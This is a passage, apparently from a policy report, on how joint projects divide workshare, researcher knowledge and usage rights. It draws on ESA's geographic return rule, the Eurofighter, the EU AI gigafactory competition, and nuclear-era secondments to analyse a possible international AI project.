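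ESA also weights contracts by their technological interest, which makes it harder to satisfy a member with routine work. Suppose 50 of the member's 170 came from building work that ESA counted at half its value. The member's weighted total would be 145 out of 975 and its coefficient would fall to about 0.74, even though its firms had earned the same money. The weighting roughly accounts for John Matthews's point about gains that accumulate.

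The agency also guarantees a minimum. According to ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*, the main rule since March 1997 has been that each member's coefficient must reach a set level, such as 0.98, by the end of a given period. The founding convention originally set the floor at 0.8. Each category of programme has its own minimum, so a member can't be told to accept little work on satellites because it has plenty on rockets.

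Making up one member's deficit shifts work away from the others. Assume a floor of 0.98 and a second period in which ESA places contracts worth another 1,000. The member with the 0.85 coefficient needs contracts worth 392 over the two periods and already has 170, so its firms must win 222, or 22.2 per cent of the new contracts. The other members, who pay 80 per cent, would receive 77.8 per cent of the new contracts, down from 83 per cent in the first period.

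ESA does much of this steering before anyone bids. Its invitations to tender often restrict which countries' firms may take part, and companies forming a team must consider their partners' nationality as well as their skill. If a serious deficit persists, the convention lets the agency give correcting it priority over the normal purchasing rules. ESA also audits firms to decide which country they belong to, based on where they have their registered office, make decisions and do research, and where the work will take place. Without such checks, a company could open a small office in a country that was owed contracts and do the work somewhere else.

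De Selding reports in *ESA: GEO return is fundamental to us* that France, the largest space power in Europe, regularly criticises the geo-return system. This is unsurprising, because the member with the strongest industry would probably win more work under open competition. A European Commission report quoted in *ESA is reviewing its geo-return policy* called the rule "a source of economic inefficiency".

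ESA has decided to keep its geo-return rule but loosen it. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"* says that members were due to vote on a revised version at their 2025 ministerial meeting. The agency chose to test a more radical idea, called "fair contribution", in the European Launcher Challenge, a competition for new rocket companies. Firms would choose their partners freely, and governments would then adjust their payments to match the contracts their firms had won, according to European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*.

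In the earlier example, the member that received 17 per cent of the contracts would cut its payment from 200 to 170. Its coefficient would then be 1, provided the other members raised their combined payments from 800 to 830. If they refused, the programme would be 30 short. De Selding reports in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that some people in the industry doubt governments will accept this kind of arrangement, because it could mean subsidising one another. A finance ministry would also have to promise money without knowing how much.

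### Workshare in the Eurofighter

After France left the fighter talks in 1985, the four remaining partners divided the work in proportion to the number of aircraft each planned to buy. By the usual account, Britain and West Germany each expected to buy 250 and got 33 per cent of the work, Italy expected to buy 165 and got 21 per cent, and Spain expected to buy 100 and got 13 per cent.

This rule gives a government a reason to order more aircraft than it needs, or at least to say it will. After the Cold War all four countries reduced their planned orders, and Germany reportedly made the largest cut, to 140 aircraft. That would have reduced its share of the work to about 24 per cent. German negotiators resisted the smaller share, and in 1996 the partners settled on 180 German aircraft and a share of about 29 per cent. Germany apparently agreed to buy the 40 extra fighters largely to keep its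 factories' share of the work.

The new total was 620 aircraft, of which Britain was to take 232, or 37 per cent. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, reviewed the project under the aircraft's service name in *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011). It reported that the partners spread the design and production of components widely across the four countries, and that each country had its own final assembly line. The savings that Moravcsik expected from a single production line therefore did not extend to final assembly.

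The partners also divided some very small items. In 1995, The Independent reported that the auditors had earlier found work-sharing to be the main cause of delay. In one example, the partners had given two separate companies the job of developing a set of electronic boards for the pilot's control stick.

Britain approved £3.2 billion for development in 1987 but by 2011 expected to pay £6.7 billion. Production stayed within its £13.5 billion limit only because Britain cut its order from 232 aircraft to 160. The combined development and production cost per aircraft rose 75 per cent, from about £72 million to £126 million.

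The aircraft entered service 54 months late. The National Audit Office attributed 22 of those months to the collaborative arrangements and the other 32 to complex technology, a problem that rigid workshare rules had made worse. It found that the same causes, together with obligations to partners, accounted for £2.2 billion of a £3.5 billion cost increase. Another £1 billion was mostly the cost of capital, which rose because of the delays.

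Upgrades were slow too, because all four governments had to agree to them. Acting alone, Britain asked industry for a ground-attack upgrade to its early aircraft in June 2004 and had it ready for combat in July 2008. The four partners requested one for later aircraft in April 2005, and in 2011 they still did not expect the first deliveries until June 2012. The joint upgrade was a bigger job, at £445 million compared with £119 million, which explains some of the difference. But the partners also wanted different things. British Typhoons flew 10,000 hours in 2008–09, while each other partner's flew fewer than 4,000, and Britain had the most urgent need to attack ground targets.

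### How good are the estimates?

The National Audit Office said it couldn't price each cause separately because they were too closely connected. Complex electronics would have caused trouble even in a purely British fighter, and dividing them between companies presumably made the trouble worse. The £2.2 billion therefore includes costs that Britain would have paid without work-sharing. But it leaves out the £1 billion that was mostly the cost of capital, part of which came from delays caused by the collaborative arrangements, so the cost of work-sharing could be above or below £2.2 billion.

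Both figures also use the original budget as a benchmark, which is a poor one if that budget was wrong. The auditors thought Britain had started production on over-optimistic estimates. Their consultants found that, excluding development, a Typhoon cost about as much to produce as comparable aircraft. This suggests that the division of work did most of its damage in development, delays and upgrades rather than in production.

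Defence economists have a rule of thumb, often called the square root rule, that a joint project costs as much to develop as a national one multiplied by the square root of the number of partners. With four partners, the total development cost doubles, but each partner pays half of what it would have paid alone. Typhoon's development cost also roughly doubled, but the increase was measured from an estimate for the joint project, so it doesn't confirm the rule. A test would require a figure for what Britain would have paid to develop the same aircraft alone, which nobody has.

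France's Rafale is the obvious comparison but not a very good one, because it is a different aircraft, built in different numbers by a company that already made fighters. The space agency's defenders also lack a good comparison. They have pointed out that European companies won about 40 per cent of the world market for heavy launchers and satellites under geographic return, but without it those companies might have won more, or Europe might have had no serious space programme.

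### Why governments keep these rules

Proponents of geographic return say it gives governments a reason to pay. About 80 per cent of what members give ESA goes to optional programmes, which each member can choose whether to fund. A minister asking parliament for money can say that most of it will come back as work for local firms.

The rules also prevent one member's industry from taking all the work. Suppose A and B share the cost of a project equally and B has the better firms. Under open competition, B's firms win nearly all the contracts, so A gains 3 and B gains 13. If the partners divide the work equally, duplication wastes 4 and each gains 6. At a k of 1, A values open competition at 3 − 10 = −7 and stays out, but it values the equal division at 6. B would gain more under open competition, but it prefers the equal division to no project.

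A side payment looks better still. If the best firms did all the work and B paid A 5 in cash, each partner would gain 8 and nothing would be lost to duplication. Governments seldom choose this, probably because cash does not keep a design team together and the firms that lobby governments want contracts. B's parliament would also have to vote for a transfer to a foreign government. So the partners settle their accounts in work instead of money and lose 4 to duplication.

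OCCAR, the agency that manages joint weapons programmes for several European governments, takes a middle course. France, Germany, Italy and Britain signed its convention in 1998 and agreed to stop demanding that their share of the work on every programme exactly match their share of the funding. Instead, they would seek to balance the two across several programmes and years, which leaves more room to choose the most capable supplier each time. A country might pay for 20 per cent of a helicopter, get 10 per cent of the work, and make up the difference on a missile.

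Politicians continued to intervene. The OCCAR members bought the A400M transport aircraft together, and in 2003 its maker, Airbus, reportedly preferred a cheaper Canadian engine until European governments pressed it to choose one from a European consortium. This is a single case, but it shows that a fairer accounting rule still leaves room for political pressure. Balancing work across programmes also requires a steady supply of them. A joint AI project might be the only one of its kind. Its members could then only balance work across its successive stages, and a member still owed work after one stage would have to trust that there would be another.

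### What can members divide in an AI project?

One country can make a fighter's wings and another its tail because the parts are joined only at final assembly. A training run has no parts that can be made separately like this. In each step, thousands of chips process some of the data and calculate how the model's weights should change. They then combine their results and update the weights before starting the next step, and a run may have hundreds of thousands of steps. If half of the chips are in another country, each step can take longer because the results have to travel farther.

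A rough calculation shows how much splitting a training run between two sites could slow it down. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of changes stored at two bytes per weight comes to 2 terabytes, which would take 16 seconds to send over a link carrying a terabit per second. If the chips take 20 seconds to compute each step and then have to wait for the transfer, the whole run takes 80 per cent longer. If the sites exchange results only once every 50 steps, the delay falls to 1.6 per cent, but the two copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and may learn less well. Google has said that it trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centres, so splitting a run is workable for a company that owns both the sites and the network between them. Governments with different suppliers, power grids and security rules would probably find it harder.

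Other parts of the work are easier to share.

| Work | Would dividing it slow training? | What a member would get from its share |
|---|---|---|
| The main training site | Probably, unless the links are very fast | Physical control, power supply, skilled operators |
| Sites for running the finished model | No | Capacity it could use at home |
| Chip contracts | Yes, if members insist on slower chips | Revenue, if it has chip firms |
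| Power contracts | Little, but they follow the sites | Investment in its grid |
| Collecting and checking data | Little | A model that works well in its languages |
| Evaluation | No, unless every team has to approve the model | Early knowledge of what the model can do |
| Safety research | Little, if teams have access to the model | Expertise |
| Senior research posts | Yes, if nationality counts for more than ability | Know-how its researchers can take home |

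Duplicating evaluation work can be useful. If each team has a 0.6 chance of finding a dangerous fault, the chance that at least one of two independent teams finds it is 0.84. Having a second team make the same electronic board brings no comparable benefit. The risk is in the approval rule, because a project that waited for every national team to agree could repeat the Typhoon partners' experience with upgrades.

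Spending on chips would make ESA's formula hard to copy. Suppose the United States paid half the cost of a project and 60 per cent of the budget went to American chip companies. The American return coefficient would be 1.2 before the country received any other contract. The other members would pay 50 per cent and could receive at most 40, so their combined coefficient could not exceed 0.8. Some of the chip money would flow on to suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but that would help only those countries. A return rule for AI would have to leave chips out or give them very little weight.

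A joint AI project would have trouble measuring each member's return in money. A country might learn almost nothing about AI from a billion-dollar contract to pour concrete for a data centre, but a great deal from hosting 50 senior research posts that cost a small fraction of that. ESA designed its weighting factors for this kind of difference, though the AI project's members would probably fight over every weight.

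The main site is the most valuable part of the project to host. The host's police and courts can reach it, and the host's engineers learn to run the machines. Its power lines and cooling make it the natural place to build the next, larger site, and its chips can run the model after training. The Eurofighter partners could give each country an assembly line because each line produced complete aircraft, though at a higher cost. But four training sites with 25,000 chips each are a poor replacement for one with 100,000 unless they can work as a single machine. Otherwise, each could do only a quarter as much training in the same time.

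The work that is easiest to divide is mostly the work that a member afraid of falling behind would value least. Data collection and evaluation would keep its laboratories busy but would not enable it to build the next model by itself. Members could take turns hosting the site, changing hosts with each generation of model. The country whose turn came last would then be relying on a promise from a partner that had grown stronger in the meantime, which is the problem Powell uses to explain why states fear shifts in power.

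### The contest for Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's current competition for AI gigafactories is a partial test of the effects of dividing work among sites. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for these very large data centres, which are meant to let European scientists and companies train the most advanced models, Mobile World Live reported. Because the gigafactories are shared infrastructure for many users, with no plan to build one joint model, dividing them among several sites does less harm than it would in a joint frontier project.

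Governments wanted the EU's AI gigafactories in their own countries from the start. By June 2025, the German governing parties' coalition agreement called for at least one in Germany, and Austria's chancellor had signed a bid for Vienna, according to Infostart's *Gigagyárakat finanszíroz az EU a mesterséges intelligencia támogatására* (2025). ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that an informal call drew 77 proposals.

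The number of planned sites grew while the public money shrank. Orru (2025), in *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*, described a plan for up to five sites. The formal competition opened in July 2026 for up to seven, and EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, said in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) that these should be in at least seven member states. By then, public funding was capped at €10 billion, half the original figure, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*.

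Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that up to four sites must eventually have at least 75,000 advanced processors each, and up to three must have at least 100,000 each. If all seven were built to the minimum, they would hold 600,000 processors in total, with no more than a sixth at any one site. Ten countries are competing to host: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland for the smaller sites, and Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain for the larger ones. Austria is not among the 18 states that signed the purchasing agreement.

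The funding rules go further than geographic return. Under guidance EuroHPC JU issued before the competition, a government must commit money for a site on its own territory and at least match the EU's contribution to it. If no consortium there wins, the government owes nothing. In a project that crosses borders, each government pays only for the part on its own soil. ESA collects money from its members and then tries to return it as contracts, whereas here the national share can stay in the country, apart from what the winners spend on imported chips. France has already promised to buy €100 million of computing capacity from whichever project wins "on French soil".

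The guidance limits favouritism in the choice between consortia by giving governments no role in evaluating bids. However, the expectation of at least seven host countries already determines much of the winners' geographic spread.

The competition has moved slowly. On 22 October 2026, three weeks before the original deadline, no one had yet submitted a bid, according to unnamed sources cited in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). This alone is weak evidence of a problem, since bidders often wait until the last days. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) later moved the deadline for the smaller sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets and commit their money. The deadline for the larger sites moved to 30 December 2026 to give bidders more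 time, El Derecho reported. Because the money was tied to national sites, the timetable also depended on national budgets.

The case suggests that governments will press for a site of their own even when the partners are close allies and the subsidy per site is modest. It does not show that France and Germany fear each other's data centres, because governments that wanted only jobs, investment and nearby computing power would have behaved in the same way.

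Eight other states, including Sweden, Ireland and Hungary, signed up to contribute without competing to host a full-sized site. The guidance lets these states buy computing time from sites elsewhere. Most of the eight are small countries that could hardly expect to host a gigafactory, but they were apparently willing to pay for one abroad as long as they could use it.

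## What knowledge do seconded researchers take home?

Research posts are valuable to a member state partly because seconded researchers eventually take home what they learn. These researchers are on loan from national employers, such as universities, companies or government laboratories. While helping to build the shared model, they learn how to build the next one, and may later do so for a purely national programme.

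Members have reason to argue over which posts their researchers get, even when each member fills the same number. Suppose A and B each send 40 researchers. A's researchers check data, while B's run the main training site. When all 80 go home, B has the core of a team that could train a model alone, and A does not. A could object to B's researchers running the site, but if they are the best people for the job, excluding them would make the shared model worse.

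### What documents leave out

Who comes home matters more to a government if the project's documents leave out some of what it needs to know. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, examined how much such documents leave out. As quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they defined explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", which people can store and copy. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps could not be. People mostly pass it on by working together.

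*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints the study, which draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. One interviewee thought that a new designer needed five years to become useful. Another had tried and failed to put everything into a classified textbook. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a motive to claim that experience mattered more than computer programs. However, the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

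Attempts to copy a bomb provide evidence that does not depend on the designers' opinions. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets also had plenty of other material. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post about a history of the hydrogen bomb, cites a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of intelligence reports in the safes after the war. But no Soviet scientist had worked on the American project, and the Soviet team took four years to build a close copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

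Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. The documents did save some work, because they gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

MacKenzie gives approximate dates for the early programmes:

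| Programme | Time to first test | What it had from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942–45 | 3 years | No bomb to copy |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | 4 years | Stolen documents, but no veterans |
| Britain, 1947–52 | 5 years | Veterans of Los Alamos |
| France, 1955–60 | 5 years | Veterans of work on nuclear materials, but not on bomb design |
| China, about 1955–64 | 9 years | Soviet training and equipment, but little about bomb design |

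These times are a poor measure of how much veterans helped. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took time however much its designers knew. Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, while other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff to Britain's project.

The second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, avoids some of these problems. It could use the country's existing nuclear material and read the Los Alamos documents, but few of its first staff had designed a bomb. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no success until 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so inexperience may not fully explain the failures.

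The same problem occurs in open science. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) describes Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which is roughly how long a crystal keeps vibrating once set ringing. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat them. Collins attributes this partly to missing tacit knowledge and stresses the importance of personal contact between scientists.

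### The British at Los Alamos

The closest historical parallel to a joint AI project with seconded staff is the British mission to Los Alamos during the Second World War. Fakley's *The British Mission* counts nineteen British scientists there, excluding two visiting consultants. They were less than 1 per cent of a technical staff that grew to about 3,000, but six of them headed joint groups. *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo, 2023) identifies three of the six. Otto Frisch led Critical Assemblies, Egon Bretscher led Super Experiments, which concerned the hydrogen bomb, and George Placzek led Composite Weapons.

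Most of the others worked on bomb assembly and on implosion, which uses explosives to compress the bomb's core. The Americans kept the British out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

Piccolo explains that the United States had been reluctant to share at all because it worried about what Britain would do commercially after the war. The two governments settled the matter in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, which recognised an American right to limit Britain's postwar commercial advantages from the project. As with the FS-X fighter, a relative-gains fear between allies changed the terms of cooperation but did not prevent it.

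The US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 (the McMahon Act) ended the sharing of nuclear weapons information with other countries, including Britain. British scientists still in America lost access even to reports they had written. The last of them left Los Alamos in April 1947, and the two governments did not resume sharing until 1958.

The scientists kept what they had learned despite the McMahon Act. William Penney, one of the six group heads, went on to lead Britain's bomb project, which began in 1947 by trying to copy the Nagasaki bomb. He and his former colleagues wrote a working manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful because he remembered the American work remarkably well and had secretly taken papers with him.

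The British scientists who returned from Los Alamos could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they often did not know how to make the parts. In MacKenzie's account, their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was sketchy, as one would expect, since they had been excluded from the groups working on it. But they also struggled with the shaped explosives, even though they felt confident in that subject and the British physicist James Tuck had made an important contribution to it at Los Alamos. Their exclusion from some groups therefore only partly explains their difficulties.

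In 1944 British officials expected 400 people to be enough for a postwar atomic research establishment. By 1952 the whole atomic programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The weapons team changed the bomb's design twice and tested it in October 1952, after five years of work.

Los Alamos gave Britain an experienced leader, a design known to work and a good idea of what the job involved, but it did not save Britain most of the labour. Fakley, a British defence official, thought the postwar programme would have been very different without the wartime collaboration. He also wrote that when Britain and the United States compared their work in 1958, their weapons technology had developed in remarkably similar ways. If he was right, the McMahon Act delayed Britain but did not keep it behind in the basic technology.

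### The French in Montreal

A smaller group of French scientists spent part of the war at the Montreal Laboratory, a British and Canadian project to develop nuclear reactors. Two of them, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, had brought France's heavy water to England in 1940, which was the world's entire supply according to the Nuclear Museum. Britain kept both men off the committee that first studied the bomb, but they ran separate experiments that indicated a chain reaction was possible.

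Halban was the Montreal laboratory's first director, and Kowarski later led the construction of Canada's first reactor. In November 1944 Halban visited his former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in newly liberated Paris. The visit alarmed the Americans, because Britain had promised in the Quebec Agreement not to pass information to other countries without American consent. A joint AI project could have the same problem if a member sent a researcher with close ties to a country outside the project.

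Kowarski and several other Montreal scientists joined France's new atomic energy commission after the war. Kowarski led the work on the first French reactor, which started up in December 1948. The chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had studied how to extract plutonium, led the team that isolated France's first sample of it in 1949.

The French researchers' work in Montreal did not teach them how to design a bomb. When France began its weapons programme in 1955, it apparently developed its own design. By 1957 the programme employed more than 750 people, not counting those producing plutonium, and that number tripled in two years. The Montreal researchers helped most with the kind of work they had done in Canada, so a government worried about a partner should look at which teams the partner's researchers join as well as how many the partner sends.

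### A. Q. Khan and Urenco

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is the best-known example of someone taking nuclear technology home. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a consortium that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had formed to enrich uranium. Urenco used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the kind of uranium suitable for a bomb. The subcontractor asked Khan to help translate German documents on an advanced model, which gave him access to designs he didn't need for his ordinary work. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers, and soon took charge of an enrichment programme.

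It is hard to tell how much of Pakistan's success came from the documents and how much from Khan's skill. Khan understood the metals, knew what a working plant looked like and knew where to buy parts. But he had not designed the centrifuges, and Pakistan's engineers needed several years to get them working well.

The later spread of Khan's centrifuge designs helps to separate the value of drawings from the value of skill. His suppliers and associates sold designs and parts to Iran and Libya. Iran received its first drawings in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without ever getting a plant working. The drawings were clearly not enough, though a lack of skill wasn't the only problem, because both countries also faced foreign pressure and had to work in secret.

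Pakistan had a similar experience with the bomb itself. American officials cited by MacKenzie said that China had given Pakistan a proven design, but that Pakistan still needed several years to master the explosive system.

Khan worked for a subcontractor and was not seconded to Urenco. A joint AI project could vet its seconded researchers carefully and still leak its methods through a translator, a chip supplier or a software maintenance company.

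### What could an AI researcher carry home?

Some of what an AI researcher learns is easy to write down. A training recipe specifies which data the model sees and in what order, how large each step of learning is, and how these settings change as the model grows. A researcher could memorise the main points or copy the files. Data choices are also easy to record, although the reasons for rejecting a source may have been discussed only in conversation.

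Knowing what failed is also valuable. Suppose the project tests 40 changes to its training method at $2 million each, for a total of $80 million, and only 5 help. A researcher who remembers those 5 could let a laboratory at home confirm them for $10 million and skip the other 35. Fuchs's documents helped the Soviet team in roughly this way.

Debugging judgement is the hardest knowledge to write down. When a large training run starts to go wrong, the cause may be a bad batch of data, a faulty chip or a setting that worked only for smaller models. An experienced engineer may have a good idea of which to check first, and perhaps of whether to stop the run. A wrong guess could waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips. New staff probably learn this judgement best by working through such problems with someone who has seen them before, as bomb designers did.

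AI researchers could also apply their knowledge sooner than designers of bombs or fighter aircraft can, because they need only chips and software, and much of the software is free.

### How long would it stay useful?

There is a good argument that members should worry less about this than governments did about the bomb. AI methods change quickly, and one that gives a project an advantage this year may be common knowledge next year. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, and published a description of its training. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models, so R1 may not have been entirely independent. But DeepSeek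 apparently didn't need to hire anyone from OpenAI to get this close.

Knowing that something is possible is useful in itself. MacKenzie describes how Britain's 1952 test helped persuade the French that they could build a bomb too. OpenAI's release may have had a similar effect by showing other laboratories that this kind of training was worth pursuing. If so, a joint project would give away part of its lead by releasing a model, even if none of its researchers left.

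A remembered method is also of limited use without compute. Suppose a member has 5 per cent as many chips as the project, and its returning researchers know how to train an equally good model with half the usual compute. The member can now do what would once have taken 10 per cent as many chips as the project has, which is a large improvement but still leaves it far behind. A member with as many chips as the project could use the method in full. Members should therefore worry mainly about what researchers take home to the few countries with a great deal of compute, probably including the leading power. Smaller members may have more to fear from American researchers returning to American companies than Washington has to fear from smaller members' researchers returning home.

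In the summer of 2025, Meta hired more than a dozen researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory, reportedly offering some of them packages worth $100 million or more. It is unlikely to have offered so much only for methods that might be out of date within a year. Meta may have been paying for judgement, which probably stays useful longer than specific methods, or for talent that the researchers had before they joined those companies. A joint project can't give a member state that talent, because the state's researchers had it before they left home.

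If the project's own models eventually do most of the debugging and design, fewer people will learn these skills, and more of what is worth taking will be in the model weights.

### Remedies and their costs

Members could agree on national staff quotas, which would look fair and be easy to defend at home. But a quota that counted only people would miss most of what affects how much knowledge they take home. Britain had only 19 scientists at Los Alamos, yet they headed six groups. A better rule would also count senior posts and the teams they were in. This rule would sometimes force the project to turn down the best candidate, and it couldn't help the smallest members much. A member with 2 per cent of 400 posts would have only 8 researchers, probably too few to cover every important team.

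Compartments limit what each person sees, but they work poorly if a member has researchers in every one, because those researchers can combine what they learned when they get home, as the British did in their manual. To prevent this, the project would have to keep a member's researchers out of some compartments, which would give that member good reason to feel like a junior partner. Compartments can also lower the quality of the work, because they keep people outside a project from seeing and criticising it. American bomb designers relied on experienced outside colleagues for that criticism.

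The project could employ researchers directly instead of borrowing them, so that they took orders and pay from the project and had no job held for them at a national laboratory. But a government that expected to lose its best people for good would be reluctant to let them go, and might send weaker ones. Many members would also lose one of their main reasons for joining, which was to have their researchers learn and come back. Direct employment would only delay the transfer of knowledge, because contracts end and people move home.

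Cooling-off periods are meant for knowledge that quickly loses its value. Suppose other laboratories will discover one of the project's methods in nine months, and a returning researcher's laboratory needs three months to put it to use. Without any restriction, that laboratory gets a six-month advantage, which a six-month cooling-off period would remove. If 200 researchers left each year and the project paid each of them $500,000 to wait six months, this would cost $100 million a year, which is little for a project that spends tens of billions. Google DeepMind has reportedly done something similar, keeping some departing staff in Britain on full pay for up to a year.

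Such a period does much less to limit the transfer of judgement, because researchers still have it when the period ends. It would also be hard to enforce against a government. A company can ask a court to stop a former employee from joining a competitor, though California's courts generally refuse, but no American court could have stopped Penney from building a bomb for Britain.

Hausenloy and colleagues would combine several of these measures in MAGIC, their proposed global AI monopoly. Its scientists would work in compartments and be banned from similar work after they left. They would also accept strict background checks, monitoring of their private lives and secrecy agreements they could go to prison for breaking. Many good researchers would probably refuse such a job, particularly if a company offered more money and fewer restrictions.

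### Compartments and safety

The strongest reason to let researchers talk to one another is safety. Suppose five teams use the same training method, which has a dangerous fault, and each has a 0.6 chance of finding it. If no team may tell the others, the chance that all five learn of the fault is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If they share what they find, only one team needs to find the fault, and the chance rises to about 99 per cent. These figures assume that the teams look independently, but sharing would still help a great deal if they didn't.

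Secrecy brought the Manhattan Project close to an accident. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had not been told enough about their material to handle it safely. They did not realise that storing too much enriched uranium together, especially in water, could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos insisted that it could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew this, and the army gave way.

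An AI project would find it hard to share only its safety findings, because they are difficult to separate from its other research. For example, one way to make a system safer is to get the same performance from a smaller model that people can understand more easily. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that applying such a technique to the largest models could make them much more capable. They therefore want MAGIC, the consortium they propose, to vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from its own member countries. They concede that centralising and suppressing safety research could make it less efficient, and suggest an alternative network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, which would give up some security and control.

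Written warnings may not be enough either. If Western scientists needed two decades and personal contact to repeat a measurement on sapphire, an outside team could easily fail to reproduce a subtle fault in a model from a report alone, and might then wrongly conclude that the fault was not real. The team that found the fault could send someone to demonstrate it, but that person would also know much about how the model was trained.

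The project could appoint a small group of safety reviewers with access to every compartment. They could pass warnings between teams and judge how much detail to include. They would also learn more about the whole project than almost anyone else, so each member state would want its own researchers in those posts and would worry about researchers from other states holding them.

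## How are access and benefits divided among members?

Most members of a joint AI project would expect to gain mainly from using the finished model, so they would need a rule for dividing its use. Shared scientific facilities have had such rules for decades, and usually give each member usage rights, meaning a fixed share of the time or capacity, in proportion to its contribution.

### Shares of use at existing facilities

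Fifteen governments signed the International Space Station's governing treaty, the Intergovernmental Agreement, in 1998, and NASA set the partners' percentage shares in memoranda with the other space agencies. Russia keeps the whole of its own segment. In the rest of the station, Europe and Japan each keep 51 per cent of the laboratory they built. The United States gets 46.7 per cent of both laboratories, and Canada gets 2.3 per cent of both in return for its robotic arm. The partners then divided the resources needed to run experiments, chiefly electrical power and astronauts' working time.

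| Facility | Who gets what (per cent) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Space Station outside the Russian segment (power and crew time) | United States 76.6, Japan 12.8, Europe 8.3, Canada 2.3 | Equipment supplied |
| ALMA telescope (observing time) | Europe 33.75, North America 33.75, East Asia 22.5, Chile 10 | Share of costs, with Chile's 10 for hosting |
| Largest EuroHPC supercomputers (computing time) | European Union usually 50, the host and its partners 50 | Share of costs |
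| Smaller early EuroHPC machines (computing time) | European Union 35, the host and its partners 65 | Share of costs |

Europe has half a laboratory but only a twelfth of the crew time. If the astronauts have 35 hours a week for research, Europe gets about three, and an experiment that needs ten hours of crew time takes more than three weeks. A member of an AI project would be in a similar position if it had a full legal right to the model but few chips to run it on.

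ALMA is a radio telescope in the Chilean desert. Astronomers from all the regions compete for observing time in one review, and the observatory works down the ranking while trying to keep each region close to its share of the time. The winners normally have sole use of their data for a year, after which the observatory publishes them. A region with a larger share therefore gets early access to more data, but other regions can normally use those data after a year.

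The founding regulation of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, ties the EU's share of computing time to its share of the cost. The EU paid half of the roughly €500 million cost of Jupiter, in Germany, and half the cost of LUMI, in Finland. Finland shares the other half of LUMI's computing time with a group of other countries according to what each paid.

Host countries and their partners can count on their half of the hours, but researchers from all the participating countries compete for the EU's half, and reviewers choose among their proposals. A country with strong laboratories can win far more of that time than its population or payments would suggest. The competition probably produces better science than national quotas would, but it favours the countries that are already ahead.

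The EU can also use its portion to attract partners. *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Canada has obtained access to Jupiter and the other EU-funded supercomputers for its researchers and start-ups. The EU gained an important ally in AI, though the two together remain well behind the giant American data centres.

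### Barter and resale

Members' needs change, so fixed shares work better if members can trade them. The Space Station agreement lets each partner barter or sell any part of its allocation on terms the buyer and seller settle themselves. If the user is from outside the partnership, every partner has to agree.

The partners also tried to pay each other in equipment and services instead of cash. Europe paid NASA for launching its Columbus laboratory largely by supplying two connecting modules for the station. It covered its share of the common running costs with cargo flights, and later by building the service module that powers NASA's Orion spacecraft. The Italian space agency made its own deal with NASA, supplying cargo modules in return for some of the American research time and flights for Italian astronauts. These arrangements let European governments meet obligations to the United States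 by paying European firms.

Barter is risky because one side may stop wanting what the other has promised. Japan agreed to build a module with a large centrifuge, partly in exchange for the launch of its own laboratory. NASA cancelled the module in 2005, after Japan had built much of it. NASA still launched the laboratory, but a less generous partner might have renegotiated the deal.

A country with cheap electricity could offer power in exchange for computing time, and the Netherlands could offer priority on chip-making machines. Members could also sell computing time they didn't need, but resale can widen the gap between members, depending on the price. Suppose member A has 30 units of computing time it cannot use, each worth 3 to member B. At a price of 2, A gains 60 and B gains 30. At a price of 0.5, A gains 15 and B gains 75. A member with only one possible buyer will probably get a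 price closer to 0.5, so A should want a minimum price or the right to sell to any member.

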